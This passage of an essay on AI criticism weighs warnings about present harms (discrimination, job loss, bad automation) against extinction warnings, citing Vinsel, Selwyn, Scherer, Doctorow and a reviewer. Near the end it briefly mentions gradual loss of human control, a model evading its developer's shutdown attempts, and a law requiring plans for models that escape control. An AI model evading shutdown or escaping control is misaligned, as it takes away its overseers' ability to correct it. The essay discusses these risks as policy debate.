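Critics usually recommend talking about other AI harms rather than staying silent. Kayser-Bril would return to the documented problems that politicians were discussing before the extinction warnings, including discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes. Emily Bender told the BBC, in remarks excerpted by the Tech Policy Lab, that talk of danger to humanity draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Journalists can interview the victims of these harms, and courts can compensate them. Warnings about such harms may also be better at getting people to act, since messages about jobs and children did best in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

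Lee Vinsel invented the word "criti-hype" to describe people who were worried about technology that already existed. A warning about the present can also promote a company if the critic accepts the company's claims about what its product can do. Neil Selwyn, who studies education at Monash University, writes in a post for the National Education Policy Center that he has felt drawn to criticise classroom headbands that read brain activity and AI that detects emotions, though hardly any schools use them. He argues that many education technology companies mainly want to develop an idea that will attract investors, so a critic who treats the idea as a serious threat helps to sell it.

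Warnings about jobs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Senator Bernie Sanders released a report that said AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer says the report's key source was ChatGPT, which Sanders's staff had asked to judge which occupations were vulnerable. Scherer complains that even the industry's opponents have accepted its story that AI is about to transform everything. *Russell's Teapot*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, likewise lists mass unemployment beside extinction among the predictions that keep investors enthralled. The experiment on managers by Merritt and colleagues is evidence against this view, because the video about job losses made them less willing to adopt AI.

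Scherer would prefer critics to deny that AI is powerful. Calling AI a bubble would surely not attract investors, but the warning also has to be true. He relies on a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, and on the claim that chatbots cannot stop making things up. Models have since improved enough to write most of the code at Anthropic, so critics who followed his advice would now be misinforming people.

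Critics can more honestly avoid flattering AI by describing what it does badly and whom it harms. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode says AI is far more likely to kill someone's grandmother through a badly automated refusal of Medicare, the American health insurance for older people, than to hunt humanity to extinction. This gives readers no reason to think better of the software, but a company can answer a complaint about errors by selling a more accurate version. Blix and Glimmer also object that critics who concentrate on face recognition's errors miss the larger harm, because face recognition that never misidentified anyone would still serve a racist system of policing.

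Vinsel's own remedy, from 2024, is to start with people's suffering and then look for the technology. Selwyn repeats his example of the sociologist Julia Ticona, who found people in insecure jobs at phone shops and petrol stations and learned how they used their mobile phones. She had no company's promises to repeat because she did not start with a fashionable app. This seems the most reliable way to criticise technology without advertising it.

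An approach that starts from existing pain can't be applied to extinction, however, because nobody has suffered from extinction yet. Researchers who use this approach find a harm only after it has begun. That is soon enough to limit the damage from most harms, but after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it.

The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow doesn't think this is much of a loss. In a book published in June 2026, he calls catastrophic AI risk "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy", according to the review *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*. He argues that talk of catastrophe supports the companies' claim that ever more capable AI is inevitable, which persuades employers to spend on AI instead of staff. The reviewer replies that the companies' motives are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and cites an argument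 by the blogger Ozy Brennan that even a 1% risk would justify substantial precautions. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average.

The reviewer also suggests a way to bring the two subjects together. Doctorow's "reverse centaur" is a person whose employer forces them to assist a machine, such as a warehouse worker who must keep to a pace set by an algorithm. If institutions keep replacing human judgement in this way, people could gradually lose the skill and authority to correct AI systems, without any sudden takeover. A warning about this could count as an existential-risk warning, because it describes a permanent loss of control, but it would not portray any product as godlike. The idea of a machine that managers obey might still appeal to investors.

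Warning only about present harms would also leave out the sudden disasters that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which need different precautions. An inspector who checks hiring software for discrimination would not discover that a model could evade its developer's attempts to shut it down. California's SB 53 requires large developers to plan for a model that escapes their control, and legislators who had heard only about present harms would have had little reason to include that requirement.
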